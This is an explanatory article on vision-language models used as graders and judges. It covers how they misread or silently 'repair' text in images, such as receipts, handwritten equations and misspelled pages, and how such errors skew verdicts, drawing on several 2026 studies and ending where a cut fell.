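# Transcription errors in judge rationales: how automated graders misread text in images and score answers by the misreading

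## What a vision-language judge does and where misread text enters

A vision-language model, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give one a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total. Developers and teachers also use these models as judges to mark answers. The judge receives the receipt, the question and an answer from another source. Its main output is a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. It also writes an explanation, called the rationale.

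Rationales often quote the image. Sometimes the image contains no such text, and the judge marks the answer against the false quotation.

In published designs for these models, a vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another component converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model then writes one token at a time, each depending on the image, the instructions and everything written so far. No step guarantees an exact copy of the characters on the page. A model that writes "18.40" has produced likely text, and a different number may be more likely where the print is faint.

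### Why models mark answers about images

Free-form answers are hard to mark mechanically. "18.40", "eighteen forty" and "the customer paid $18.40" are all correct, but a program that compares strings accepts only one of them. People can mark such answers, but slowly. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied an entrance exam that produced 1,752 handwritten copies and needed a team of four to seven graders for each subject. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) adds a model judge to human raters for scale and reproducibility. Verdicts also serve as rewards for training other models. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, warn that a judge's blind spots can then pass into the model being trained.

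Researchers have used vision-language models as judges for about three years. Late in 2023, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, had GPT-4V, OpenAI's GPT-4 with image input, score captions and compare generated pictures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the practice its usual name and its first broad benchmark in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model). They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs and compared eleven models' judgments with those of human annotators. The annotators also found hallucinations in the judges' written analyses.

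### What goes in and what comes out

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function M that takes a question q, an image v and a response r, and returns a score s = M(q, v, r), typically from 1 to 5. A judge may instead return a preference between two responses or a ranking of several. In practice, the input also includes instructions for the judge and often a rubric, a list of what earns marks.

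In Schaus and Ronval's complete example, an 8-point question asks for all solutions of a trigonometric equation. The model receives a cropped image of the question and the handwritten solution (an artificial one, to protect the students), along with five criteria worth 2, 2, 1.5, 2 and 0.5 points. It returns a justification, feedback for the student, and a true or false for each criterion. An ordinary program then adds up the points. Here the justification quotes a line in which the writer took only the positive square root and cites the missing negative root. The model withholds 2 points, so the solution scores 6 out of 8.

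That deduction is correct. But if the writer had put ± in front of the root and the model had missed the sign while reading, it could have written the same justification word for word, and it would still have deducted the 2 points.

Some judges write a rationale before the verdict, so a misquotation in the rationale becomes part of the text from which the model generates the verdict. Schaus and Ronval's model writes its justification before the true and false values, and the judge in *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* explains before it scores. Other judges write no rationale. One of the prompts in *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) requires the judge to decide from the image and reply with exactly yes or no, so a misreading can change the verdict without appearing in the output.

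Even a rationale written before the verdict is an imperfect record of what produced that verdict. Khan and colleagues found judges that identified an error when justifying a score but failed to lower it.

### A receipt, misread

In this invented example, a receipt lists coffee at 9.80, bread at 4.10 and cheese at 4.50, followed by the line "TOTAL 18.40". The question is "What is the total?" and the answer to grade is "18.40". The judge is instructed to check the answer against the image, give its reasons and end with pass or fail.

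The 8 is faint, and the model generates a 3 instead. Its rationale is "The receipt shows a total of 13.40. The answer gives 18.40, which does not match." The model then fails a correct answer, an error called a false penalty.

Every step after the misreading is sound. If the receipt did show 13.40, failing the answer would be right, so a reviewer who sees only the question, the answer and the rationale has no reason to object. Someone has to look at the receipt or add up the three items to find the error. The same misreading can also cause a false acceptance, because the judge would have passed an answer of "13.40".

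### The same receipt under different arrangements

The judge above scores a single answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, so a misreading affects how it judges both. If both answers correctly say 18.40, both look equally wrong, and the judge chooses between them on something else, such as wording. If one says 18.40 and the other says 13.40, matching the misreading, the judge picks the wrong answer.

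Judges seem to catch errors more easily when they compare two answers. Khan and colleagues planted errors in good answers about images and tested four models as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, with several prompts each. Judges that scored one answer at a time gave the damaged answer the same score as the original in 25% to 48% of cases. Judges that saw both answers side by side failed to pick the original in 12% to 23% of cases. These are somewhat different failures, so the gap only roughly indicates how much comparison helps.

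Comparison also takes more runs, since ten answers need only ten separate scores but form 45 pairs. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, which would take 90 runs for ten answers.

A judge may also have a reference answer, which is known to be correct. In *Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns 0 or 1, so it doesn't need the image. If the reference is "18.40", the faint digit can't mislead the judge, as long as whoever wrote the reference read the receipt correctly. This works because the answers in that study are short facts. Good references for open-ended questions are much harder to obtain.

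The effect of a misreading is less clear when the judge has both the reference and the image, as in *From Knowing to Abstaining*. If the judge misreads 18.40 on a receipt as 13.40, its reading conflicts with the reference, and an instruction to decide "based on the image" favours the misreading. The reference can also influence the reading, so that the judge writes down what would have been correct instead of what is in the image, an error known as repair. The exam workflow in *Hybrid E-Assessment in Higher Education* (2026) has a check that could expose this error. It sends the same image to a model twice, once with the correct solution and once without, and compares the results.

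The last difference is whether the model that grades the answer sees the image. Schaus and Ronval use one stage, in which a single call takes the image and returns a verdict. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) also use one stage in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, with a prompt that asks for a transcription and a grade in the same call. In two-stage grading, one model transcribes the image and a second step grades the transcript without seeing the image. Handwriting systems worked this way before language models existed, and *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes transcription as their error-prone first step. Some recent systems still use two stages, including one in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) that converts handwriting to LaTeX, a typesetting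 language for mathematics, and grades the result. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) have one model turn circuit homework into text and GPT-5.1 grade that text.

In a two-stage setup, the reading model might transcribe the receipt's total as "TOTAL 13.40", and the grader would then fail the correct answer, "18.40", while quoting the transcript accurately. The grader cannot see the image, so it cannot correct the digit. But a person can compare the transcript file with the receipt. A one-stage judge may leave only the text quoted in its rationale to check.

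### Counting transcription errors

A transcription error is a difference between the text in the image and the text that the judge, or its reading stage, writes down. Levine and colleagues include missing text, invented text and misread expressions. They separate these from errors in applying the rubric, where the judge has the right text but marks it wrongly. In one of their examples, a student's photograph was rotated by 90 degrees. The model's output noted the rotation but also included a correct final answer that the student had not written.

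The size of a transcription error is usually given as an edit distance: the smallest number of single-character substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the correct text gives the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of characters in the reference transcript, a human-verified record of the text in the image. "TOTAL 18.40" has 11 characters, counting the space. Misreading it as "TOTAL 13.40" is one substitution, so the character error rate is 1/11, or about 9%. If the whole receipt has 300 characters and the rest is right, the rate is 1/300, or about 0.3%. Word error rate counts whole words instead, so on the total line it is 1/2, since one of the two words is wrong. Both rates can exceed 1 when a model adds text, as *Multimodal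 LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) points out. For example, reading "hello" as "hello world" adds six characters to a five-character reference, which gives a character error rate of 6/5, or 1.2.

The receipt judge failed a correct answer despite a character error rate of only 0.3%. This metric counts every edit equally, whatever its effect on the meaning. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, compare two single-letter errors. Any reader will correct "strategicallv", but misreading the agency acronym AGFD as ACFD changes the organisation's name with no visible sign of error. They propose weighting each edit by severity, from 0 for a cosmetic change to 1 for an error that reads naturally but is false. Misreading 18.40 as 13.40 falls near the top of that scale because 13.40 is also a plausible total. Amounts of money are especially vulnerable to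 severe errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of 1,250.00 becoming 12,500.00, a tenfold change from three edits.

### Four cases that look alike

A wrong number in a rationale can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. In each row below the receipt says 18.40.

| What happens | Answer | Rationale | Verdict | Correct verdict |
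|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge misreads the image | 18.40 | Receipt shows 13.40, answer gives 18.40 | Fail | Fail would need a different receipt: pass |
| The judge follows the answer's claim | 13.40 | Receipt shows 13.40, answer agrees | Pass | Fail |
| The judge misquotes the answer | 18.40 | Receipt shows 18.40, answer gives 13.40 | Fail | Pass |
| The misreading is irrelevant | "Three items" | Three items, total 13.40 | Pass | Pass |

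A judge that follows the answer's claim is the hardest kind to recognise. It accepts "13.40" because the answer gives that figure, although it reads 18.40 when asked directly. Later sections call this response anchoring. Its written output looks the same as that of a judge that misread the 8 and then accepted the same wrong answer. Park and colleagues separate the two by asking the judge the question directly. They count a failure when the visually wrong response scores at least as high as the correct one, and attribute it to perception if the judge also gets the direct question wrong, or to anchoring if it gets that question right. The test is a proxy, since a model may read a faint digit differently from one run to the next. The distinction still matters in practice because a sharper photograph may fix a misreading but will do little for a judge that already reads the number correctly.

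Misquoting the answer is not a transcription error in the sense used here, because the judge reads the receipt correctly, though the answer loses the same mark. It is the easiest of the four errors to catch, because the answer is already text and a program can search it for the words that the judge quotes in its rationale.

The irrelevant misreading is a transcription error that doesn't affect the grade, because the question in the table was how many items the customer bought, not the total. A misread number can be harmless even when the judge uses it. If the question is whether the customer spent more than 10, a judge that misreads the total as 13.40 still gets the right result. Sun and colleagues show a real case from circuit homework in which the model misread two parts of a student's solution, but the grade was right because the rubric did not cover them. They add that such a success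 hides the failure and leads users to overrate the model's reading. The error impact rate is the share of transcription errors that lead to a grading error. It depends on the questions as well as the model, since the same misread 3 would lead to a lost mark if the question asked for the total.

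## Experiments on reading: when models write text the image does not show

A transcription error can come from poor visual evidence, as when the 8 on the receipt is faint and a 3 fits the remaining ink almost as well. It can also come from expectation, when the digit is clear but the model writes a different one because it fits the surrounding text better. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filling a gap in the evidence from overriding evidence that is there.

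Expecting text to be correct usually helps a model read it. Most words are spelled correctly and most receipt totals are right, so a model that uses context, as people do, will read a smudged page better than one that reads each character in isolation. But a grader has to find the mistakes in a text, which is where expectation leads to repair, the error of writing what would have been correct instead of what is on the page.

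To measure repair, researchers need images that contain known mistakes. They can then ask a model for a plain transcription and check whether the mistakes remain.

### False equations in real handwriting

In the most careful of these experiments, *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) built false arithmetic equations from pen strokes in CROHME, a series of competitions in recognising handwritten mathematics. A program lined up one writer's digits and symbols to form, for example, 37 × 9 = 533 (the correct product is 333). It also made the true version of each equation from the same strokes, so the two images differ only in one digit, which is off by one, two or three. Nobody has to label the images, because the program generated them from known digits.

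Ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, read each image three times. They have between 4 and 38 billion parameters and include versions of Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and InternVL. Each received a short instruction to transcribe the handwritten expression into LaTeX and output nothing else. A repair is a transcription that gives the true equation, here 37 × 9 = 333, instead of the false one in the image.

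### Repairs expected by chance

Some apparent repairs may be ordinary misreadings. A model that reads badly will sometimes turn a 5 into a 3, and if the 5 is the false digit, the result looks like a repair. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore estimate how many such repairs each model's usual digit confusions would produce.

They start with images of the same equations in which a handwritten triangle replaces the operator. The line is then neither true nor false, so arithmetic can't help a model read the digits. They count how often a model reading these images writes digit v where the image shows digit w. They add 0.1 to every count, so that no confusion has a probability of zero, and convert the counts into probabilities, C[w, v].

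Next they take the model's misreadings of the false equations, keeping only those with the right operator and the right number of digits in each number. For each of these misreadings, the probability that random digit errors would have produced exactly the true equation is

q = ∏ C[wᵢ, tᵢ] / (1 − ∏ C[wᵢ, wᵢ])

Here wᵢ is the digit written at position i, tᵢ is the digit at that position in the true equation, and each product runs over all the digits. The numerator is the probability of reading the false digit as the right one and every other digit correctly. The denominator is the probability of misreading at least one digit, because the calculation covers only readings that contain an error. The sum of q over all these misreadings is E, the expected number of repairs. The ratio of the observed number, O, to E measures how far repairs exceed chance.

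Suppose a model reads each digit correctly 98% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 in 0.5% of cases. To repair 37 × 9 = 533 by chance, it must read the 5 as a 3 and the other five digits correctly. The probability of this is 0.98⁵ × 0.005, or about 0.0045. The probability of at least one error in six digits is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 0.114. So q is about 0.04, which means about one misreading in 25 would be a repair by chance. If the model makes 50 such misreadings and 20 of them are repairs, E is 2 and O/E is 10.

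To meet the criterion, a model must have a 95% interval for O/E whose lower end is above 2, and the excess must pass a significance test. The threshold is 2 instead of 1 because the formula assumes that digit errors are independent, which could make E too low. An E that is too low by a factor of up to two can't produce a pass on its own. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also ran a check with placebo digits, which were neither written nor correct. Models wrote these less often than their confusions predicted, with O/E between 0.00 and 0.65, so the method doesn't seem to exaggerate repairs.

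### Results on new equations

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama first tested whether models repaired false equations more often than they misread true ones as false. That test failed, and it did not account for how often each model misreads digits in general. They chose the confusion-based measure afterward, so they treat only one later test as fully confirmatory. It used 300 new pairs of equations in the handwriting of 105 people. Before generating the images, they set the rule that at least 8 of the 10 models had to meet the criterion.

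Nine of the ten models made between 6.6 and 19.5 times as many repairs as digit confusions predicted. The tenth, GLM-4.6V-Flash, made 8 repairs, against 3.8 expected. All ten models together made 431 repairs, against about 42 expected.

Repairs were uncommon, making up between 0.9% and 8.0% of each model's readings of false equations, but they were a large part of the errors. Of all the misreadings that kept the form of the equation, 36% replaced the false equation with the correct one.

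Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave the same images to three commercial models.

| Model | Repairs | Expected by chance | O/E (95% interval) | Share of readings | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7 to 15.3) | 3.4% | Met |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8 to 7.5) | 1.1% | Not met |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1 to 28.1) | 1.2% | Met |

Sol may still repair equations as it reads them. It misreads so rarely that 300 equations are too few to tell, and its interval runs from no excess to more than seven times the expected number. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired at almost the same rate and only just met the criterion, in a run that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama added after seeing the other results. Luna's figures are hard to interpret because only a third of its readings of true equations had the form of an equation, and most of the others contained unrelated notation.

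Sol and Opus each transcribed about 94% of the true equations exactly, but Sol transcribed only 86% of the false ones exactly and Opus only 83%. Exact repairs, where the model wrote the corrected equation, account for about one percentage point of each gap, and other failed transcriptions make up the rest. False equations are harder for these models to copy even when they don't correct them.

### The same digit in two equations

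A model that repairs a digit may have failed to make it out, or may have made it out and still written another. To tell these apart, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama kept the digit and changed the sum in front of it. For example, the same handwritten 4, with identical pixels, might end both 12 + 2 = 14, where it is correct, and 12 + 7 = 14, where the correct digit would be 9.

All ten models wrote the competing digit more often when the arithmetic required it, by 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points over 300 such digits. When the models were asked only which digit was last, the difference shrank to between 0.0 and 4.4 points. The test favours a large effect because the competing digit was the one that models most often confuse with the written one. When the competing digit was picked at random, the effect was about two-thirds as large and still clear in nine of the ten models.

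Kawakatsu and Ishiyama then asked for the digit and the whole equation in a single reply, and some models contradicted themselves. When the arithmetic favoured the other digit, individual models named the written digit correctly but replaced it in the equation in up to 13.7% of their replies. The opposite contradiction appeared in at most 1.4% of replies. When models gave the equation first, they tended to name a digit that matched it, even if the equation was wrong. An early repair in a judge's rationale could carry through to the verdict in the same way.

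In many cases the model clearly has the information it fails to transcribe. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3.5-9B. In images where the written digit conflicted with the arithmetic, the classifier recovered the written digit 99.2% of the time, but the model's own transcriptions contained it only 57.0% of the time. When they blocked the model from using the numbers before the equals sign while it wrote the result, repairs in these images fell from 29.7% to 7.0%, and in Gemma-4-12B from 20.7% to 2.7%.

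Bad handwriting explains only some of the repairs. In about half of the 431 repairs in the main test, the same model had read the digits correctly three times out of three when the image showed them without the operator and equals sign. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also transcribed 60 false equations, mixed with true ones, without knowing which were which. Kawakatsu misread seven of the false ones and Ishiyama misread three, but none of their errors produced the true equation. This human baseline is limited, though, because it has only two readers and both designed the test.

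### Typed equations, scans and photographs

To test whether models also correct false arithmetic when no image is involved, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave the ten models the same equations as typed text and told them to copy exactly. No model corrected more than 0.7% of the false equations, and five corrected none. The instruction for typed text was stricter than the one for images, but this explains only part of the difference. When the image instruction also forbade corrections, the highest correction rate among the models was still 6.2%. The corrections therefore depend on the step from image to text, and a test with typed answers would miss them.

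The results on degraded images are weaker. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama again required 8 of 10 models to meet the criterion, but only 7 did on images made to look like scans. Total repairs fell from 431 to 235, while the number expected by chance fell only from 42 to 31. Models made fewer misreadings that kept the form of an equation, and a smaller share of those were repairs. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a model should rely more on context when the ink is hard to read. Models may follow the arithmetic instead of the image only when they have a well-formed equation to complete. Given these counts, the effect may also have been too small to detect in three of the models.

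Rates were much higher on photographs of handwritten solutions from FERMAT, a collection of school mathematics solutions with deliberate errors. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama picked 232 solutions in which one number after an equals sign was wrong and had each model transcribe them three times. The correct number replaced the written one in 7% to 32% of readings, depending on the model. They could not compare these counts with each model's digit confusions, and the chance baseline they had planned to use was badly calibrated. In a cruder comparison across all ten models, the correct number appeared in place of the wrong one 1,040 times, while an equally distant placebo number appeared 3 times.

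A full solution gives a model more text from which to work out the right number, which may explain why the rates are higher for the photographs. Rates on real pages can exceed the 0.9% to 8.0% found with clean equations. All of these solutions contained an error, so 32% is not a typical rate for exam grading.

### Remedies and their cost

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested several ways of reducing repairs and checked how each affected the transcription of true equations. They count a remedy as successful for a model if the model no longer meets the criterion and its O/E has clearly fallen by more than half.

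| Remedy | Models tested | Successful | Exact transcription of true equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to correct | 10 | 2 | Falls by more than 5 points in two models |
| Separate question for each symbol | 10 | 1 | At most 3.6% |
| Each symbol cropped and read alone | 10 | 6 | Falls by 24 to 85 points |
| Fine-tuning on equations | 3 | 1 | Rises by 5 to 7 points, but other expressions fall by 15 to 24 |
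| Fine-tuning on equations and other expressions | 3 | 0 | Rises by 4 to 7 points |
| Blocking use of the numbers before the equals sign | 7 | 0 | Falls by more than 5 points in one model |

Cropping shows the trade-off most clearly. A model that sees one symbol at a time can't be misled by the surrounding arithmetic, but it also loses the context that makes a badly formed 7 recognisable. Asking the models about one position at a time failed more completely because they lost track of which position they were on.

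The easiest remedy is an instruction. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama added one sentence telling the model to transcribe exactly what was written, even if the equation was wrong, and to correct nothing. Repairs fell in all ten models, but by such different amounts that a user would have to test the sentence on each model. Gemma-4-12B's repair rate fell from 6.8% to zero, and it lost only one point of accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 4.6% to 3.0%, with no drop in O/E. GLM-4.6V-Flash counts as a success in the table, but it hadn't met the criterion without the sentence either, and its accuracy on true equations fell by 12 points.

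Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, looks better in practice than its zero in the table suggests. Training on a mixture of equations and other expressions reduced the share of readings with repairs by 3.0 to 6.1 percentage points and raised accuracy on both kinds of material. None of the three models met the criterion; the drop in O/E was too uncertain to count as success. The main doubt is whether the benefit carries over to other material. The training equations had errors only in the result, and just one of the three models also improved on equations with errors in the other numbers.

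Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested more reasoning in only one model, Qwen3.8-27B, and it didn't help. With thinking mode on, the model repaired about as much relative to chance as with it off, and the surrounding arithmetic had a larger effect on how it read identical digits.

### Misspelled documents

Prose creates weaker expectations than arithmetic, where the numbers in a sum fix its result. Lee and colleagues at Amazon tested whether models also repair misspelled words. They took web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered each text as a one-page document, 1,455 in all. In some versions they scrambled the inner letters of words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". In others they swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord") or for random ones ("xkpmewqi"). The print was clean and sharp, so every character was legible.

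The experiment covered 15 systems. Eight were general-purpose vision-language models, five were vision-language models specialised in text recognition, and two, Tesseract and docTR, were traditional recognition programs that have almost no knowledge of language. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of the traditional programs by at most 0.7 percentage points. The rate rose by up to 3.4 points for the specialised models and up to 6.9 for the general-purpose ones, although for Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, it rose by no more than 0.2.

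Lee and colleagues then counted how often a system that misread an altered word wrote the original, correctly spelled word instead. For scrambled English words, this happened in 0% of misreadings for the two traditional programs and Gemini 3 Flash, 24% for GPT-5.4-mini, 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised model. In places the paper describes these as shares of all altered words, but the error rates are too low for that. Qwen3.5-4B misread only 3.0% of the scrambled words, so it restored about 0.8% of them, while olmOCR-2-7B restored about 2.8%. These rates are similar to those in the equation test, where the systems also copied most mistakes unchanged and corrected a small share.

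In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Lee, Mohta and colleagues tested two sizes of one model on 1,706 documents. When Qwen3-VL-4B misread a word with similar-looking substitutions in the scientific papers, it wrote the original word 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. Choosing a bigger model therefore does not reliably prevent these repairs.

The newer version also reports errors outside the altered words. On the English pages with scrambled words, Qwen3.5-4B misread 2.2% of the unaltered words, up from 0.35% on clean pages. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. The two models would have scored the same on a test of clean text. If the same happens with handwriting, a student with poor spelling could lose marks on sentences that contain no mistakes.

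To see when rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words altered with similar-looking letters, but none of the random strings, which offer no familiar word to restore. It restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. About 4% of the time it gave an unrelated word, usually a prominent one from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" in place of "Leonardo". But it gave wrong words for 2.8% of unaltered words too, so the alterations caused only some of these errors.

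Lee and colleagues also tried instructing models not to correct the text. The instruction reduced the damage from alterations by roughly 30% to 50% in two models and slightly raised their error rates on clean pages. As with the equations, the instruction is worth adding but leaves much of the problem in place.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic editions

Both of these experiments use artificial pages, and models know modern English and simple sums very well. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) uses scans of printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. It compares five open vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and Kraken. The versions of Kraken were trained on similar editions.

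The vision-language models made different kinds of errors from Kraken and Tesseract, but overall accuracy didn't separate the two groups. In Greek, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. In Arabic, Kraken had the lowest rate at 3.1% and Tesseract the highest at 24.6%, with the vision-language models in between. When a vision-language model misread the letters of an Arabic word, it produced another real word 45% of the time, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract. A real word in the wrong place is harder for a proofreader to notice than nonsense. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating a word, added formatting code, or inserted Latin letters into Arabic lines.

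Karamolegkou and colleagues also rendered new pages with altered text. Shuffling the order of the words made little difference, but shuffling the letters had a large effect on the vision-language models. At the strongest setting, their median error rose by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 points in both languages for the traditional programs. This fits with the models writing the text they expect instead of the text on the page, but they might also just be bad at unfamiliar letter sequences. A higher error rate doesn't show that the output moved towards real words.

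To separate these explanations, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much each piece of output depends on the image. For a token t, the image gain is

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

The gain is near zero if the model would have produced the token without the image. In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B had lower gains when it replaced a whole word than when it made a small error such as a wrong accent, which is consistent with guessing words from context. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. Its whole-word errors depended heavily on the image, so it seems to have used the image and still got the word wrong. The two models' errors have different causes but look the same in the transcript, so a reviewer can't tell them apart.

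This may be why the remedies were so inconsistent. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried a method called M3ID, which compares the model's predictions with and without the image and favours text that depends on the image. It lowered the median error of both Qwen models in Greek, by 1.1 and 1.7 points, but raised it in Arabic, by 7.8 and 2.9. A similar method that compares the image with a noisy copy helped in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. The researchers also had a language model correct the finished transcripts without seeing the page, which improved four of seven systems in Greek and made six of seven worse in Arabic. Even where this correction works, it is a poor choice for grading because it can erase a student's mistake in the same way a repair does.

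### Student solutions and questions closer to grading

Seong, Liermann and colleagues (2026), in *When VLMs 'Fix' Students*, studied repair, which they call over-correction, in handwritten solutions of several lines, the setting that matters most for teachers. They tested 15 models on the FERMAT solutions and found that BLEU, a common transcript score, hides the problem. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words or symbols a transcript shares with the reference, and a transcript that corrects the student's one wrong digit still shares nearly all of them.

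The alternative metric, PINK, uses a language model to grade the transcript against a rubric and deducts points for over-correction. This changed the ranking of the models substantially. GPT-4o lost many points for correcting students' errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked as the most faithful. Human experts preferred PINK's assessment in 55.0% of comparisons and BLEU's in 39.5%, which supports PINK but leaves considerable disagreement. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also now well behind current models.

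Kawakatsu and Ishiyama object that a count of corrections mixes up how often a model misreads with what it writes when it does. In one of their tests, GLM-4.6V-Flash corrected only 1.8% of its readings, but that was 31 times as many as its digit confusions predicted. Qwen3.5-9B corrected 10.4%, or 12 times as many as predicted. The ratio is the better guide to the cause, but the plain rate matters more to a teacher choosing a grading system, since a wrong answer read as correct earns the same undeserved mark whether the model guessed or slipped. Graders of real exams have reported the same kind of correction.

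The wording of the request also affects how often models make this error. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama showed models a false equation and asked what number the student had written as the answer. Gemma-4-12B gave the correct result instead of the written one in 8.2% of its replies. When asked to copy the number even if it was wrong, the model never made this mistake on the same images. With the first prompt, it may have taken "the student's answer" to mean the answer the student should have given. Many grading prompts use similar phrases.

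These results apply most directly to two-stage grading, where the first model has the same task as the models tested here. If it repairs the student's error, the transcript contains a true equation and the grader has no error to find. It is much less certain how far the results apply to a one-stage judge, which also has a question, a rubric and often a reference answer. Such a judge could repair more errors because it knows the right answer, or fewer because it is looking for mistakes. None of the transcription tests includes a verdict, so they can't be used to calculate an error impact rate.

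The task closest to a judge's verdict is a yes-or-no question in *DiploMat* about whether the student's answer is correct. Gemma-4-12B said yes to 18% of the false equations. All nine models that gave usable replies were better at telling true equations from false ones when the equations were typed, so reading from an image reduces their accuracy. But the test doesn't link a wrong yes to a particular misread digit. A model that answers only yes or no also doesn't write out the equation, which is when most of the repairs in the same-digit test appeared. Asking a judge to transcribe the work before grading it may therefore introduce some of the errors that the transcript is meant to expose.

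## Experiments on judging: whether the judge uses what it reads

A judge that marks a wrong total as correct may have misread the receipt, or it may have read the receipt correctly and accepted the answer anyway. The two failures need different remedies, so it matters how common each one is.

### Misreading the image or following the answer

Park and colleagues define the two failures formally. Let F be the facts about an image as people have verified them, P what the judge perceives, and W what a wrong answer describes, so that W ≠ F. The judge scores the wrong answer w and a correct answer c. It fails when

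s(w) ≥ s(c)

A tie counts as a failure because the judge has not penalised the false description. A failure is a misperception if P ≠ F and response anchoring if P = F.

Nobody can observe P, so Park and colleagues use the judge's reply to the direct question described earlier as a stand-in for it. They ran this test on two open 7-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, which learned to judge from text-only examples. The last column of the table shows a version of Flex-Judge that they trained further.

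| Outcome | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Perception-Judge-Flex-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.5% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Misperception | 14.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Response anchoring | 16.4% | 14.1% | 7.6% |
| All errors | 30.5% | 23.5% | 14.3% |

Anchoring accounts for 54% of the first judge's errors and 60% of the second's. In their conference slides, Park and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a bigger problem than poor perception. But the gaps are only 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points, and they depend on how well one question sorts the errors. A safer conclusion is that the two failures are about equally common in these judges.

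Both judges distinguished the wrong answer from the correct one more than 80% of the time when the wrong answer contained a reasoning mistake as well as a wrong visual detail. Their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. For example, an answer that misquotes a receipt but reasons soundly from the misquotation is harder for them to catch.

### Training against anchoring

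To train their judge, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 examples, each with three answers to the same question. They began with answers that matched the ground truth. A strong model such as GPT-5 then listed three to six relevant visual details and rewrote each answer twice. The first rewrite changed a visual detail but kept the reasoning, and the second also added a reasoning error. Park and colleagues discarded rewrites that still reached the right final answer.

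The judge then learned by reinforcement learning to rank the correct answer first, the one with the visual error second and the one with both errors last. For each example it wrote five evaluations. An evaluation earned 1 for the right order, 2/3 if two neighbouring answers had swapped places, 1/3 for a worse order and 0 for the reverse order. The method, GRPO, compares each reward R with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

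A = (R − μ) / σ

Training makes evaluations with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the five rewards are 1, 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the mean is 0.6. The first three rewards are above the mean, so the judge learns to write more evaluations like those.

Anchoring fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and misperception from 9.4% to 6.7%. The larger drop in anchoring is roughly what one would hope for, since the training rewards applying visual evidence more than it improves vision. But the test answers contained the same kind of edit as the training answers, and the gains were smaller on a general benchmark of human judgments. There, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with people's choices between two answers 64.5% of the time, up from 62.3%.

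It is uncertain how far these figures apply to text, because the edits mostly change colours, counts and positions. The data do include some text, since 14% of the training examples come from a collection of scanned receipts and the prompt that asks for visual details mentions text and numbers. However, the error rates combine these cases with the rest.

The direct question is also less reliable for text. In the same-digit test described earlier, some models named a digit correctly and then wrote a different one in the full equation. A judge that does this in a rationale has made a transcription error, but its correct answer to the direct question would make the error look like anchoring. Conversely, a judge that gets the direct question wrong may have passed the answer because it followed the answer's claim rather than its own misreading.

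### Answers that give more detail

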